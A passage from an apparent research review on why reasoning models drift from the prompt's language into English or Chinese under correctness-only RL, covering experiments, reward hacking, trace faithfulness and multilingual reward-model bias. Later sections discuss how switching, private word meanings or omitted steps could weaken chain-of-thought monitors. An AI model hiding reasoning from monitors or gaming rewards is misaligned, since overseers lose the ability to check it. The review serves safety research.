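| Training | English BLEU | German BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| French–English agent frozen | 36.3 | 30.8 |
| Success reward only | 29.6 | 33.2 |
| With a KL penalty | 30.8 | 33.2 |
| With the original translation data | 35.2 | 32.2 |
| With Elastic Reset | 36.3 | 32.9 |

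The KL penalty compared the messages with a separate English language model, so it mainly constrained fluency. It recovered little of the lost accuracy, while Elastic Reset recovered all of it and kept most of the gain in German.

After testing the method on a small model that completed film reviews, they applied it to LLaMA-7B, an open model from Meta, which they trained to answer technical questions. The reward model had learned from Stack Exchange votes. Ordinary training with a KL penalty reduced the share of programming problems the model solved on its first attempt from 11.0% to 7.8%. With Elastic Reset, the share stayed at 11.0% and the reward rose at least as much. The researchers caution that they judged success with the same kind of reward model they trained against, which could hide overfitting to it. By this stage, "drift" also meant something broader than in the translation game.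 The tests measured lost programming ability and a poorer fit to human-written text, but not which language the model used.

### What carries over to a single policy

In all these games, the reward depended on an outcome, such as a deal or a correct German sentence, and did not constrain the form of the messages. Similarly, checking the final answer to an arithmetic problem does not constrain the reasoning. The first agent in the translation game had learned to write only English, so its drift produced bad English, but a multilingual policy can switch to another language that it writes well. A fluency score from a multilingual language model might then hardly change.

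The limits of fluency constraints also apply to multilingual reinforcement learning. Any score that depends only on the text, including one for writing in the target language, cannot measure whether the text fits the problem. A policy could score well with fluent Ukrainian sentences that have little to do with its answer.

Mutual adaptation mostly does not carry over to training against a grader. "Punk" could mean "child" only because the second agent learned to read it that way. An automatic answer check, or a reward model that stays fixed during training, cannot learn a new code. A policy can still exploit the way a fixed grader already responds to certain text, as the negotiating agents did when they repeated their demands. Updating the reward model during training brings back some of the mutual adaptation, and Noukhovitch and colleagues note that such updates make drift worse.

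Hidden reasoning falls between the two cases. The policy that writes the reasoning also reads it before answering, and each update changes how it does both. Words in the reasoning could therefore develop private meanings without a second agent, even under a fixed grader.

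## Does rewarding only correct answers push reasoning into the dominant language?

The question drew attention in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek described its reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Zero. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the company applied GRPO directly to a pre-trained model, without first training it on examples of good reasoning. The reward gave equal weight to a correct result and to putting the reasoning inside the required tags. Accuracy on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The model also occasionally mixed English and Chinese in a single piece of reasoning.

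The developers attribute the language mixing to the pre-training data, which covered several languages but was mostly English and Chinese. That explains which two languages appeared, but not whether the reward made mixing more common. The KL penalty could hardly have prevented drift, since its coefficient was only 0.001 and the developers replaced the reference model with the current policy every 400 updates. But as *When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language* points out, DeepSeek did not measure how far the language drifted or in which direction.

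Li and colleagues looked for the training stage that causes the mixing. They tested models from different stages on MATH500, a benchmark of 500 math problems, in English and Chinese. Models trained with verifiable rewards mixed languages most, followed by models with only pre-training, then models with supervised or preference training. This suggests that verifiable rewards increase mixing, but the models also differed in other ways. For example, DeepSeek-R1, the successor to R1-Zero, was also trained with a reward for language consistency. A cleaner test compares one model before and after training that rewards only correct answers.

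### Training on translated arithmetic

*When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language* reports that comparison for three small models: OLMo-2 1B, trained mostly on English, and the more multilingual Llama-3.2 3B and Qwen-2.5 1.5B. The researchers used GPT-4o to translate training problems from GSM8K, a collection of school arithmetic problems, into five languages. They redid translations to which an automatic quality model gave low scores, and checked that the translations kept every number. They then trained each model separately in each language.

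The table shows results on translated GSM8K test problems. The values before training follow from the changes that the paper reports.

| Model | Language | Accuracy (%) | Target-language words (%) | English words before training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 1B | Chinese | 25.5 → 59.8 | 75.8 → 0.3 | 7.1 |
| OLMo-2 1B | Japanese | 7.2 → 52.6 | 86.2 → 2.3 | 16.9 |
| OLMo-2 1B | Korean | 6.6 → 46.5 | 93.7 → 14.3 | 5.2 |
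| OLMo-2 1B | Thai | 2.5 → 29.7 | 81.7 → 1.4 | 9.5 |
| OLMo-2 1B | Ukrainian | 7.4 → 45.2 | 75.8 → 0.3 | 6.0 |
| Llama-3.2 3B | Chinese | 62.0 → 69.4 | 95.5 → 94.1 | 8.8 |
| Llama-3.2 3B | Japanese | 56.0 → 62.6 | 97.0 → 96.4 | 2.8 |
| Llama-3.2 3B | Korean | 46.8 → 61.3 | 90.5 → 82.4 | 7.6 |
| Llama-3.2 3B | Thai | 58.3 → 74.6 | 94.2 → 84.1 | 6.1 |
| Llama-3.2 3B | Ukrainian | 53.8 → 70.9 | 82.9 → 0.3 | 16.0 |
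| Qwen-2.5 1.5B | Chinese | 62.1 → 63.4 | 92.3 → 92.9 | 7.9 |
| Qwen-2.5 1.5B | Japanese | 35.6 → 43.1 | 96.5 → 95.8 | 1.5 |
| Qwen-2.5 1.5B | Korean | 38.7 → 42.2 | 96.7 → 94.3 | 1.2 |
| Qwen-2.5 1.5B | Thai | 36.6 → 68.3 | 87.2 → 8.3 | 9.4 |
| Qwen-2.5 1.5B | Ukrainian | 34.8 → 39.7 | 98.8 → 99.3 | 0.7 |

In seven of the fifteen runs, the model switched almost entirely to English, which the researchers call cross-lingual collapse. In the other eight, it kept at least 82% of its words in the target language. No run ended in between, as should happen if drift reinforces itself. Accuracy rose in every run, by 17 to 45 points in those that collapsed and by 1 to 16 points in the others. Part of that difference comes from OLMo, which began below 10% accuracy in four of the five languages and so had more room to improve.

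The researchers conclude that drift depends on how much training text a language has, with little drift in Chinese and Japanese, some in Korean, and severe drift in Thai and Ukrainian. The table supports this only loosely. Llama kept reasoning in Thai but drifted away from Ukrainian, Qwen did the opposite, and OLMo drifted away even from Chinese. Each combination has only one result, so chance may also have decided some of the close cases.

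Counting words by script is crude, but Ukrainian and English use different scripts, so the near-zero shares are reliable. Some other figures are less certain because an appendix contradicts the main results. The appendix gives a fall of 97.6 points for Llama in Ukrainian, while the main results give 82.6. For OLMo's use of Ukrainian on MATH500, the appendix gives a final share of 29.8%, compared with 0.1% in the main results.

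Translated problems are a smaller concern than they may seem. An awkward translation makes a problem harder to understand whichever language the model reasons in, so it does not obviously favour English. But it could if English word order in the translation prompts the model to respond in English.

### Harder problems and larger models

Qwen kept its Korean on GSM8K even when the researchers doubled the training to 2,000 updates. They then repeated the 2,000 updates with harder problems from another collection, SimpleRL-Zoo, added to the mix:

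| Test | Training problems | Accuracy | Korean words |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | GSM8K only | 43.1% | 94.0% |
| GSM8K | With harder problems | 47.5% | 14.5% |
| MATH500 | GSM8K only | 27.1% | 86.5% |
| MATH500 | With harder problems | 46.7% | 2.1% |

The researchers attribute the switch to harder problems widening the gap between the model's English and Korean reasoning. That is plausible, but they did not measure the gap, and the added problems differ from GSM8K in more than difficulty. The result does show that a model can appear stable on one set of problems and switch languages on another. The switch also spread beyond mathematics. On general-knowledge questions in Korean, the model trained with harder problems wrote 23.4% of its words in Korean, compared with 71.6% after training on GSM8K alone. Its accuracy was 33.4%, compared with 31.5%, so English brought little benefit.

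Larger models split the same way. OLMo-2 7B went from 81.2% Chinese words to 0.3% when trained in Chinese, while its accuracy rose by 34 points. When trained in Korean, it went from 82.3% Korean words to 0.2%, and its accuracy rose by 58 points. Llama-3.1 8B kept more than 90% of its words in the target language in both cases, and its accuracy rose by about 8 points. Size alone therefore does not prevent the switch, at least up to 8 billion parameters. Above that size, the evidence comes from finished systems such as DeepSeek-R1, which are hard to compare because their training differed in many ways.

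### Undoing supervised training

The models so far had received only general instruction training before GRPO. Wang and colleagues started from a model that had specifically learned to reason in the target languages. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Base on 500,000 English reasoning examples and 10,000 in each of French, Portuguese, Japanese, Korean and Thai. They then trained it with GRPO on correctness alone, as a baseline for their own method. The results are for MMATH, a benchmark of difficult mathematics problems:

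| Language | Accuracy (%) | Reasoning steps in the target language (%) |
|---|---|---|
| French | 25.3 → 33.7 | 79.2 → 3.1 |
| Portuguese | 27.0 → 32.8 | 58.8 → 1.8 |
| Japanese | 7.7 → 32.1 | 96.6 → 0.0 |
| Korean | 21.0 → 34.6 | 90.2 → 0.1 |
| Thai | 22.2 → 31.5 | 89.6 → 0.2 |

This baseline removed nearly all the target-language reasoning that the supervised stage had taught. The result also extends the evidence to French and Portuguese, which share a script with English, because Wang and colleagues used a language detector instead of counting scripts. The 8-billion-parameter version kept slightly more of its reasoning in the target language, between 3.7% and 10.1% of steps on MMATH and between 14.1% and 30.2% on an easier benchmark.

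The Japanese gain of 24 points is inflated because, after supervised training, the model often got stuck repeating itself in Japanese, which lowered its starting accuracy. The French gain of 8 points is a better guide to the usual effect. A response that loops until it reaches the training limit of 4,096 tokens never gives an answer, so reasoning in English may have earned more reward on Japanese prompts simply because it avoided loops.

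Before GRPO, many of the model's correct responses already mixed languages, and the reward could reinforce them. On French problems, 25.3% of responses were correct, but only 2.9% were both correct and at least 90% in French. But in Japanese, nearly all the correct responses were at least 90% Japanese, and the model still abandoned Japanese. Since the training problems covered all five languages, reinforcing English reasoning on French problems may have made it more common on Japanese ones.

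*LANG* (2026) reports a milder result for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Plain GRPO raised accuracy on PolyMath, another multilingual mathematics benchmark, by 9.0% in relative terms, but language consistency was 16.5% lower than with a method that only prompted the model to keep to the question's language. The consistency figure compares two methods, so it does not show how much consistency changed during training.

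### Drift toward Chinese

English is not always the first destination. Wu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Language as a Latent Variable for Reasoning Optimization*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about 18,000 mathematics problems in ten languages. The model gave five responses to each problem. For four of them, the prompt named a randomly chosen language to reason in, and for the fifth the model could choose. The reward covered the correct answer and the format, so ignoring the named language cost nothing. The researchers tracked which language the model chose when the prompt did not name one:

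| Passes through the training data | Thai problems | Bengali problems |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59% Chinese, 41% Thai | 90% English, 8% Chinese, 2% Bengali |
| 1 | 82% Chinese, 17% English | 68% Chinese, 32% English |
| 2 | 28% Chinese, 72% English | 3% Chinese, 97% English |
| 3 | 99.7% English | 99.8% English |

On Bengali problems, the model moved from English to Chinese and back within about 200 updates. It may have switched to Chinese because, when told which language to use before training, it was more accurate on average in Chinese than in English. That makes the return to English harder to explain. Wu and colleagues suggest that the model had seen more English text, or that the way it splits text into tokens favours English.

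The Thai column also shows that a language used on some prompts can spread to others. The untrained model never chose English for Thai problems, but during training it also reasoned in English on prompts that named English. By the fifth pass, it reasoned mostly in English even when the prompt named another language. Wu and colleagues report that a model trained with ordinary GRPO also became English-only, but they set up that comparison to generate English responses, so it cannot show that the reward caused the change.

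Finished reasoning models show a similar preference for two languages. *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) found the most mixing when the question was in neither English nor Chinese. In those cases, the models relied mainly on English and less often on Chinese. Lin and Jurgens's examples of mainly Chinese reasoning show this use of Chinese most clearly. "The dominant language" may therefore be too simple a description for models trained on large amounts of both.

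### Do English responses win because they succeed more often?

A reward for correctness clearly leaves room for drift. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, proved this in a general form. They define a policy's drift as its average KL divergence from human language:

LD(π) = average over prompts x of KL(P_human(· | x) ‖ π(· | x))

They show that this quantity can grow without limit while the expected reward never falls. In supervised training, the quantity has a finite limit because the model has to keep matching a fixed set of examples.

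The proof does not explain a switch to English, which is itself human language. Sullivan and Koller doubt that language mixing counts as drift in their sense, because bilingual people mix languages too. They also found that separate training runs from the same model developed different unusual ways of writing. But all seven collapsed runs on translated GSM8K moved to English, so something must have favoured English.

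The usual explanation for drift toward English is that English reasoning succeeds more often. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, tested whether a difference in success is enough to cause drift. They first fine-tuned a model to have two behaviours, reasoning in English and reasoning in Chinese, only one of which answered a given set of questions correctly. When the Chinese behaviour answered correctly, rewarding only correct answers moved the model toward Chinese.

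A difference in success alone can therefore cause a switch, as the equation from Sinha and colleagues predicts. Barzdukas and colleagues also proved that, in a similarly simplified policy, the more common of two equally successful behaviours becomes even more common relative to the other.

It is less certain whether this happened in the ordinary runs. *When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language* states that English responses to Korean problems often succeed more reliably than Korean ones, but gives no success rate for each language. Its example, the pair of correct responses about two brothers' ages, comes from Qwen's training on Korean GSM8K. Qwen kept 94.3% of its words in Korean in that run, so rewarding an occasional English response is not enough to cause a switch. In a second example, Llama fails a problem in Ukrainian at step 100 and solves it in English at step 200. The model had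 received 100 updates in between, so the change of language may not be why it succeeded.

The starting accuracies allow a rough check. Before training, OLMo scored at least 45 points higher on the English problems than on any translation, and it switched in all five languages. The gaps for the other two models were smaller and did not predict which language would collapse:

- Llama's gap was 33 points in Korean, which it kept, and 26 in Ukrainian, which it lost.
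- Qwen's gap was 39 points in Ukrainian, which it kept, and 37 in Thai, which it lost.

The amount of English before training was a better predictor. Llama used the most English on Ukrainian problems (16.0% of words), and Qwen used the most on Thai ones (9.4%). This fits the earlier account of GRPO, in which an ability gap matters only if the policy produces enough English responses to compare with the others. But two cases are weak evidence, and if the conflicting appendix figure for Ukrainian is right, Llama's responses contained almost no English before training.

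The resampling test on the Ukrainian run, described earlier, also suggests that the drift depends on the supply of English responses. Making the sampling less random had a similar effect. Accuracy ended lower in both cases, but discarding responses in the first and exploring less in the second could explain that just as well as the loss of English reasoning.

The researchers also tested OLMo-2 7B on each problem in both English and Chinese, before and after training it on Chinese problems. The share solved in both languages rose from 46.4% to 79.7%, while the share solved only in English fell from 35.8% to 9.9%. They conclude that the model had learned to apply its English reasoning to Chinese questions. In support, they note that of the problems the trained model solved in Chinese, it also solved 95.7% in English. But the same calculation gives 93.7% for the model before training, when it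 still wrote mostly Chinese, so this overlap is weak evidence for their conclusion.

The drop in problems solved only in English is better evidence, because the model improved on Chinese questions while writing almost no Chinese. Its ability to reason in Chinese could still have improved without this showing in its output. Asking the trained model to solve the same problems in Chinese would show how much of the gain depends on English.

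The advantage of English may also be fairly small once a model has been trained in both languages. In *GRPO Beyond English*, Dobler, Scozzafava and colleagues (2026) trained nine models of up to 8 billion parameters on automatically generated puzzles and mathematics problems in eleven languages. Some runs gave correct responses a bonus for reasoning in English, and others gave it for reasoning in the language of the prompt. Training for English reasoning gave an average advantage of 1.3 to 4.1 percentage points, depending on the model. The difference was much larger in Bengali, Telugu and Swahili than in French, Chinese, Japanese or German.

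Every run had a language bonus, so this study cannot show whether rewarding correctness alone would have caused a switch. It also measured the advantage after 500 updates, but drift depends on the advantage during training, which may be larger at first. Dobler and colleagues' selection of models provides some further evidence. They rewarded reasoning in the prompt's language only where a model already used that language in at least 2.5% of its reasoning. For SmolLM3 and most of the post-trained Qwen3 models, Chinese was the only language besides English to meet this threshold. Such models have little reasoning in other languages for GRPO to remove.

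For a direct test, researchers could instruct the untrained policy to solve the same Ukrainian problems many times in Ukrainian and in English, then compare the success rates. Assigning the language matters because a policy that chooses freely may use English mostly on easier problems. They could then remove English's advantage during training by withholding the reward from a random share of correct English responses until both languages earned the same average reward. If the policy kept reasoning in Ukrainian over several repeated runs, the difference in success would be the cause of the original switch. If it still moved to English, something else would have to explain the switch, such as what the policy learns from other prompts.

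## Is switching language while reasoning a reward hack or a useful way to think?

Whether switching language counts as a reward hack depends first on what the designer wanted from the reasoning, because the test from Laidlaw and colleagues depends on the true reward. In the Ukrainian run described earlier, accuracy rose by 17.1 percentage points while the share of Ukrainian words fell by 82.6 points. This is an improvement if the designer wanted only correct answers, but if the designer also wanted reasoning that a Ukrainian speaker could read, almost all of it was lost.

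Someone who wants both has to decide how much each is worth. Suppose the true reward is

R = accuracy + w × share of words in Ukrainian

R then fell during the run if w is above 17.1/82.6, or about 0.21. A designer who would give up one point of accuracy to keep four points of Ukrainian (w = 0.25) should call the result reward hacking, but one who would require six points (w = 0.17) should not. The formula is crude because reasoning that is half in Ukrainian may be much less than half as useful to a reader as reasoning entirely in Ukrainian.

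This calculation shows whether the designer ended up worse off, but not whether switching language improved the reasoning. Accuracy can rise during training for many reasons, and the model might have improved as much without switching.

### Does switching help the model reach the answer?

The idea that switching is useful spread in January 2025, after users noticed OpenAI's reasoning model o1 working in Chinese or Persian on questions they had asked in English. OpenAI had given no explanation, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI's AI Reasoning Model 'Thinks' In Chinese Sometimes*. Some researchers attributed the switching to Chinese data-labelling companies, and others suggested that o1 used whichever language was most efficient for a problem. Matthew Guzdial of the University of Alberta doubted that the model was choosing a language at all and told reporters that "it's all just text to it",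 according to TechSpot.

Li and colleagues argue that mixing is a strategy that models learn because it works. They base this partly on the comparison of training stages described earlier. On Chinese MATH500 problems, Qwen2.5-32B mixed languages in 14.8% of its responses after pre-training alone and in 8.8% after supervised and preference training, compared with 77.4% for QwQ-32B-Preview. Other models fit the pattern less well. The later QwQ-32B mixed in 29.2% of responses, and DeepSeek-R1-Zero in only 10.9%, while DeepSeek-R1 mixed in 27.1% despite its language-consistency reward. Li and colleagues suspect that their choice to always take the most probable token affected the R1-Zero result, and they call their claim about the training stage preliminary.

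They also followed a small model with 1.5 billion parameters through GRPO training on correct answers. On English problems, the share of its responses with at least one language switch rose from 25% at the start to 86% at step 1,200 and 100% at step 1,800. GRPO should reinforce mixing when mixed responses score higher than monolingual ones, as they did for the first 800 steps (0.52 against 0.39 at step 400, for instance). But the reported scores measure all responses at a given step against a single average, whereas GRPO compares responses to the same problem. If the model mixed more on easier problems, the gap would overstate the benefit of mixing. At step 1,200 the monolingual responses scored higher, 0.61 against 0.56, though few remained.

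Li and colleagues tested the effect of mixing languages more directly by blocking it. They removed English words from the tokens that QwQ-32B-Preview could pick, but left mathematical notation, so that it had to answer Chinese problems entirely in Chinese. Accuracy on MATH500 fell by 5.6 percentage points, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0017). But on 118 fill-in questions from the Chinese university entrance exam, the Chinese-only responses were more accurate than the unrestricted ones. Li and colleagues think the model reasons better in Chinese on such questions but still habitually switches to English.

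Blocking English words may also lower accuracy in itself. When the model is about to write "undefined", which is one token in English, the block forces it to use a Chinese phrase that had a lower probability and may be less precise. Li and colleagues acknowledge this problem. A useful control would block a similar number of Chinese words that have good Chinese synonyms and measure how much accuracy falls.

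If switches help on some problems and hurt on others, their effects should be predictable. Li and colleagues generated the rest of a response with and without a switch, then labelled the switch by its effect on the final answer. They included some switches they had forced at points where the model could plausibly have continued in either language. In the MATH500 test set, 241 switches were helpful, 204 were harmful and 1,699 made no difference. The numbers of helpful and harmful switches would probably also be similar if a switch simply changed how the response continued and sometimes led to a better answer by chance.

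They then trained a probe, a small network that takes the model's internal activations as input, to predict the label. During generation, the probe blocked switches it classed as harmful and forced those it classed as helpful. Accuracy rose by an average of 1.62 points on MATH500 and 2.92 points on the entrance-exam questions. Each test set held only about a fifth of its benchmark's problems, so the gains amount to fewer than two more correct answers on 100 problems and less than one more on 24. The results are therefore weak evidence that whether a switch will help can be predicted.

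### Mixing languages or using the stronger one

When switching languages helps, it may do so only because the model leaves a weaker language. *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models* examined 15 languages, seven levels of difficulty and 18 subject areas, and found more mixing on harder tasks. Restricting the models to Latin or Han script (Chinese characters) notably improved accuracy, so restricting a model's tokens does not always reduce accuracy. Alternating between scripts did not cause that gain, because a model restricted to Latin letters cannot alternate between English and Arabic.

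Kwon, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Isolating the Language Shell*, varied the language of the reasoning while keeping its content the same. They took about 7,200 correct English solutions to arithmetic problems and made two more versions of each: a full translation into Korean, Chinese or German, and an English text with key terms in that language. They fine-tuned separate copies of two 4-billion-parameter models on each version. For Qwen3-4B-Base on medium-difficulty Korean problems, accuracy was 40.8% after training on mixed solutions, 35.2% after English ones and 25.6% after Korean ones. Across all the tests, five differences were clearly larger than chance. In all five, English or mixed solutions beat translated ones, and mixed solutions never clearly beat English ones.

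For the other model, Gemma-3-4B, no copy was clearly better, even though one wrote about 99% of its reasoning in Korean and another less than 1%. With only 125 problems at each level of difficulty, the tests could have missed small effects. The copies that learned from mixed solutions also drifted towards English without any reward. Qwen's copy wrote 12.6% of its reasoning in Korean on easy problems and 1.0% on harder ones, so reinforcement learning is not necessarily the cause when a model shifts to English on hard problems.

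Some developers mix languages on purpose. Son, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Pushing on Multilingual Reasoning Models with Language-Mixed Chain-of-Thought*, trained models to reason in English while keeping names, quotations and key terms in Korean. English reasoning about Korean questions, they found, often mistranslates culture-specific wording and then loses track of the original. Korean reasoning avoids that but is weaker at logic. Son and colleagues kept only training examples in which 5% to 20% of the characters were Korean. They compared the three styles on two models:

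| Test | Model | English | Korean | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korean language and culture | Gemma-3-4B | 50.3 | 40.6 | 54.9 |
| Korean language and culture | Kanana-1.5-8B | 66.2 | 67.2 | 74.6 |
| Mathematics | Gemma-3-4B | 48.1 | 25.6 | 55.8 |
| Mathematics | Kanana-1.5-8B | 60.5 | 31.8 | 57.4 |
| Knowledge and reasoning | Gemma-3-4B | 52.2 | 42.5 | 53.0 |
| Knowledge and reasoning | Kanana-1.5-8B | 64.0 | 53.4 | 64.4 |

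Mixed reasoning came first in five of the six comparisons, each based on one evaluation. It clearly beat English for both models only on language and culture, which makes sense if the benefit comes from keeping the original wording. This is the best evidence that a mixture can do something neither language does alone. But these models learned the mixed style from examples, and a model that finds its own mixture under reinforcement learning may settle on a worse one.

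Spontaneous switches often have a similar purpose. Lin and Jurgens found that many of them quote the prompt or translate part of it into a language with more training data. In 80,532 responses from three models and their fine-tuned versions, the odds of a correct answer were about 1.9 times as high when the reasoning was mostly in English as when it was mostly in the prompt's language. Semantically accurate switches were also associated with correct answers, and frequent switching back and forth with wrong ones. These are only associations, but a training experiment supports the idea that translation helps. Fine-tuning on translation alone, with no examples of reasoning, raised accuracy by 2.26 points in four lower-resource languages.

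Reasoning in the user's language does not always reduce accuracy. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared requesting it in the prompt, which models often ignored, with starting the reasoning with a sentence in the target language. On general-knowledge questions in Bengali, the second method raised the Bengali share of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's reasoning from almost nothing to 91% and lowered its accuracy from 69% to 52%. For a 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, the Bengali share rose from 1% to 91%, and accuracy rose from 51% to 62%. *Building Multilingual Bridges* (2026) similarly reports that training on English and ten other languages together kept at least 95% of responses to prompts in those languages in the right language, with accuracy within a few points of the best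 alternative.

The evidence supports a limited version of the view that switching language is a useful way to think. Many models reason better in English or Chinese, and quoting the original wording can help. But there is little evidence that alternating between languages improves reasoning in general, and some models do not need to leave the user's language.

### What a trace reveals about the model's reasoning

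The language of a reasoning trace, the text a model writes before its answer, is some evidence of how the model worked. *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models* found that the mix of scripts in a trace closely matches the mix in the model's internal representations, the numerical states it computes while writing. But a match in script does not show that the written argument produced the answer. Kwon and colleagues caution that neither the language of the output nor their tests of the model's layers directly identify the language in which it reasons internally.

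Zhao and colleagues tested how much a model's answer depends on its reasoning by swapping the reasoning between languages. They gave a 14-billion-parameter model an arithmetic problem in one language along with its own reasoning about the same problem in another, and asked for an immediate answer. The model answered 38% of the Telugu problems correctly with its Telugu reasoning and 87% with its Chinese reasoning. It answered only 40% of the Chinese problems correctly with its Telugu reasoning. The model could evidently handle a question in Telugu once it had good reasoning, although finished reasoning often contains the answer, which the model can copy.

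Translating the weak traces into English before exchanging them changed little. Zhao and colleagues say that translation usually helped, but they report gains of at most three points for Swahili traces and small losses for most uses of Telugu traces. The faults were therefore mainly in the reasoning itself, not in the model's ability to read it. Requiring a model to reason in Telugu so that users can check its work may give them a worse solution to check.

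In a second set of tests, Zhao and colleagues altered the trace. In one, they changed a number in the last sentence and counted how often the model gave that wrong number as its answer. A 32-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs did so on 12% of English problems and on 40% to 61% in the ten other languages. The two Qwen3 models did so at most 20% of the time, and usually less than 10%. But the larger Qwen3 model still relied on the trace. Its accuracy fell by 39 to 77 points, depending on the language, when the researchers removed the last third.

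Zhao and colleagues treat greater sensitivity to such changes as a sign of faithfulness, meaning that the trace reflects how the model reached its answer. By that standard, some models are less faithful in English. But a model would also ignore an altered number if it had checked the earlier steps and noticed the change, or if it had memorised the problem. The tests show that a trace's influence on the answer can depend on its language, but not that a more easily misled model produces a more faithful trace.

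A reasoning trace in any language is therefore only partial evidence of how the model reached its answer. A switch to English does not mean the model is hiding something, and a trace entirely in the user's language may be no closer to the model's actual computation. A developer who has checked that English traces are informative still has to check traces in other languages.

### Private, displayed and monitored reasoning

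If nobody will read the reasoning trace, a language switch that raises accuracy serves the designer's purpose. *Think in English, Answer in Korean* (2026) openly takes this approach for an agent that uses software tools, training the model on 20,000 Korean prompts with English reasoning and Korean answers. It does so because English reasoning had outperformed Korean reasoning on Korean prompts, and translating 30% of the English traces into Korean had brought little improvement.

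Private switching would be a hack if the training score rose while the model became worse at the questions its users ask. Suppose training on mathematics taught a model to reason in English, and it then began to misread Korean questions that depend on culture or exact wording. Its accuracy on the training problems would not reflect the loss. A developer could detect it by testing the model on questions that Korean speakers wrote, instead of on translations, before and after training.

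When reasoning is shown to users, the designer usually wants them to be able to follow and check it, which a reward for correct answers does not measure. Qi, Chen and colleagues point out in *When Models Reason in Your Language* that users may find a trace useful for oversight only if it is in their own language. Switching languages is then a reward hack if training leaves users less able to follow and check the reasoning, and if the designer cares more about that loss than about the gain in accuracy. If nobody had asked for readable reasoning, the reward was merely underspecified.

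The share of words in the user's language is only a rough measure of how well the user can understand a trace, because a fluent Korean trace can still be hard to follow. Counting how many planted errors users find in traces would be more informative.

Many users never see the original trace. According to Anthropic's documentation, as quoted in the forum discussion *Are models like Opus 4.6 doing a similar thing to o1/o3*, the company's API returns a summary of Claude 4 models' full thinking. OpenAI also showed o1 users a model-written summary. A summary in the user's language can make a language switch in the trace harmless to the reader, but only if the summary is accurate. A user who sees only the summary may miss an error in the original trace.

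Developers use automated monitors to look for signs of misbehaviour in reasoning traces, such as a plan to cheat on a test. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper by researchers from several AI companies and institutes, argues that models have to write down some of their reasoning on sufficiently hard tasks because they use the text as working memory. It warns that more training on outcomes alone could make this text less legible. Preserving the ability to monitor reasoning is a core goal of OpenAI's research program, but the company's GPT-6 Astra showed a "substantial decrease" in that ability, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. That finding concerns monitoring in general, so it is not evidence that language switching caused the decrease.

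An ordinary switch from Korean to Chinese may matter little to a monitor that reads both. Private meanings and missing steps are greater dangers. If a model gives words private meanings, it could mislead the monitor even when every word belongs to a known language. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) notes that a coherent trace may leave out reasoning that only a strong model can fill in, which is a problem if the monitor is weaker than the model it watches.

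Korbak and colleagues warn that training directly on a reasoning trace can make it reflect the model's decisions less faithfully. A language reward could therefore produce traces that look easier to monitor but reveal less about those decisions.

Switching would be a hack here if the designer relied on monitoring and, after training, the monitor caught so much less misbehaviour that the loss outweighed the gain in capability. To find out whether language was responsible, a developer could collect traces with known misbehaviour, translate them into the monitor's strongest language and run the monitor again. If it then caught the cases it had missed, the switch had weakened oversight. Otherwise, the developer would have to look for another cause, such as missing steps or words with private meanings.

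## Do reward models and LLM judges score languages differently?

Reward models and LLM judges often score languages differently, but the direction depends on what researchers compare. Most of the training runs described so far used automatic checks, which accept a correct answer in any language. A reward model or judge reads the whole response, so the language can affect the score. Researchers have measured this in three ways:

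- Ranking accuracy is how often a grader scores the better of two responses higher when both are in the same language.
- Absolute scores show whether a grader gives the same question and response equal scores in different languages.
- A choice between languages keeps the question fixed and compares responses to it in different languages.

A grader can rank responses correctly within a language but still compare them badly across languages. If it added five points to the score of every Hindi response, their order would not change, but it might score a poor Hindi response above a good English one.

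### Ranking two responses in one language

*M-REWARDBENCH* (Gureja, Miranda and colleagues, 2024) is an early multilingual test of ranking accuracy. It has about 2,900 items in each of 23 languages besides English, covering chat, safety and reasoning. Each item contains a prompt, a good response and a worse one. All the graders tested were less accurate in the other languages than in English. Accuracy fell by 3% on average for LLM judges and by more than 8% for trained reward models.

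The best grader in 2024, GPT-4 Turbo, averaged 83.5% and scored fairly evenly across languages, with 81.9% in Persian and 85.2% in French. URM, a reward model based on Llama 3.1 8B, scored 79.8% in Spanish but only 64.0% in Hebrew. Guessing would give 50%.

Newer graders score higher across the 23 languages. In *CROCO*, Zhang, Basirat and Elliott (2026) report averages of 88.2% for the reward model Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B and 90.8% for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which they used as a judge. The reward model was trained only on English preference data, although its base model is multilingual. It averaged 90.7% on six western European languages, which implies about 87.3% on the other 17. The judge's averages for these two groups differed by less than one point.

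All 23 languages have a fair amount of training text, so the test is weak evidence about languages with much less. *Fairness or Fluency?* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested seven judges on a set of languages that included Swahili and Yoruba. The judges had to pick the correct one of two answers to exam questions. They were most accurate in European languages, then Asian ones, and least accurate in the two African languages, where two judges did little better than guessing. The amount of training text cannot be the only reason, because the judges did better in Italian than in Japanese or Chinese, which have more training text. The gaps between languages were smallest in mathematics and engineering and largest in subjects such as psychology and business.

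Part of the gap between English and other languages on M-RewardBench may come from its translations. Gureja and colleagues translated the items with Google Translate, had people check the results, and removed items with several errors or with concepts specific to English. Native speakers of Hindi, Indonesian and Spanish then agreed with the original preferences on 94% to 98% of a sample. But ranking accuracy was one to three points higher with Google Translate than with a weaker system, so human translations might raise it further.

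Later papers describe the translations differently. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) calls the benchmark machine-translated, which is roughly right. *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (Zhou, Resck and colleagues, 2026) wrongly calls it fully human-translated. This matters because the paper's study of absolute scores uses these translations.

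### Scoring the same content in different languages

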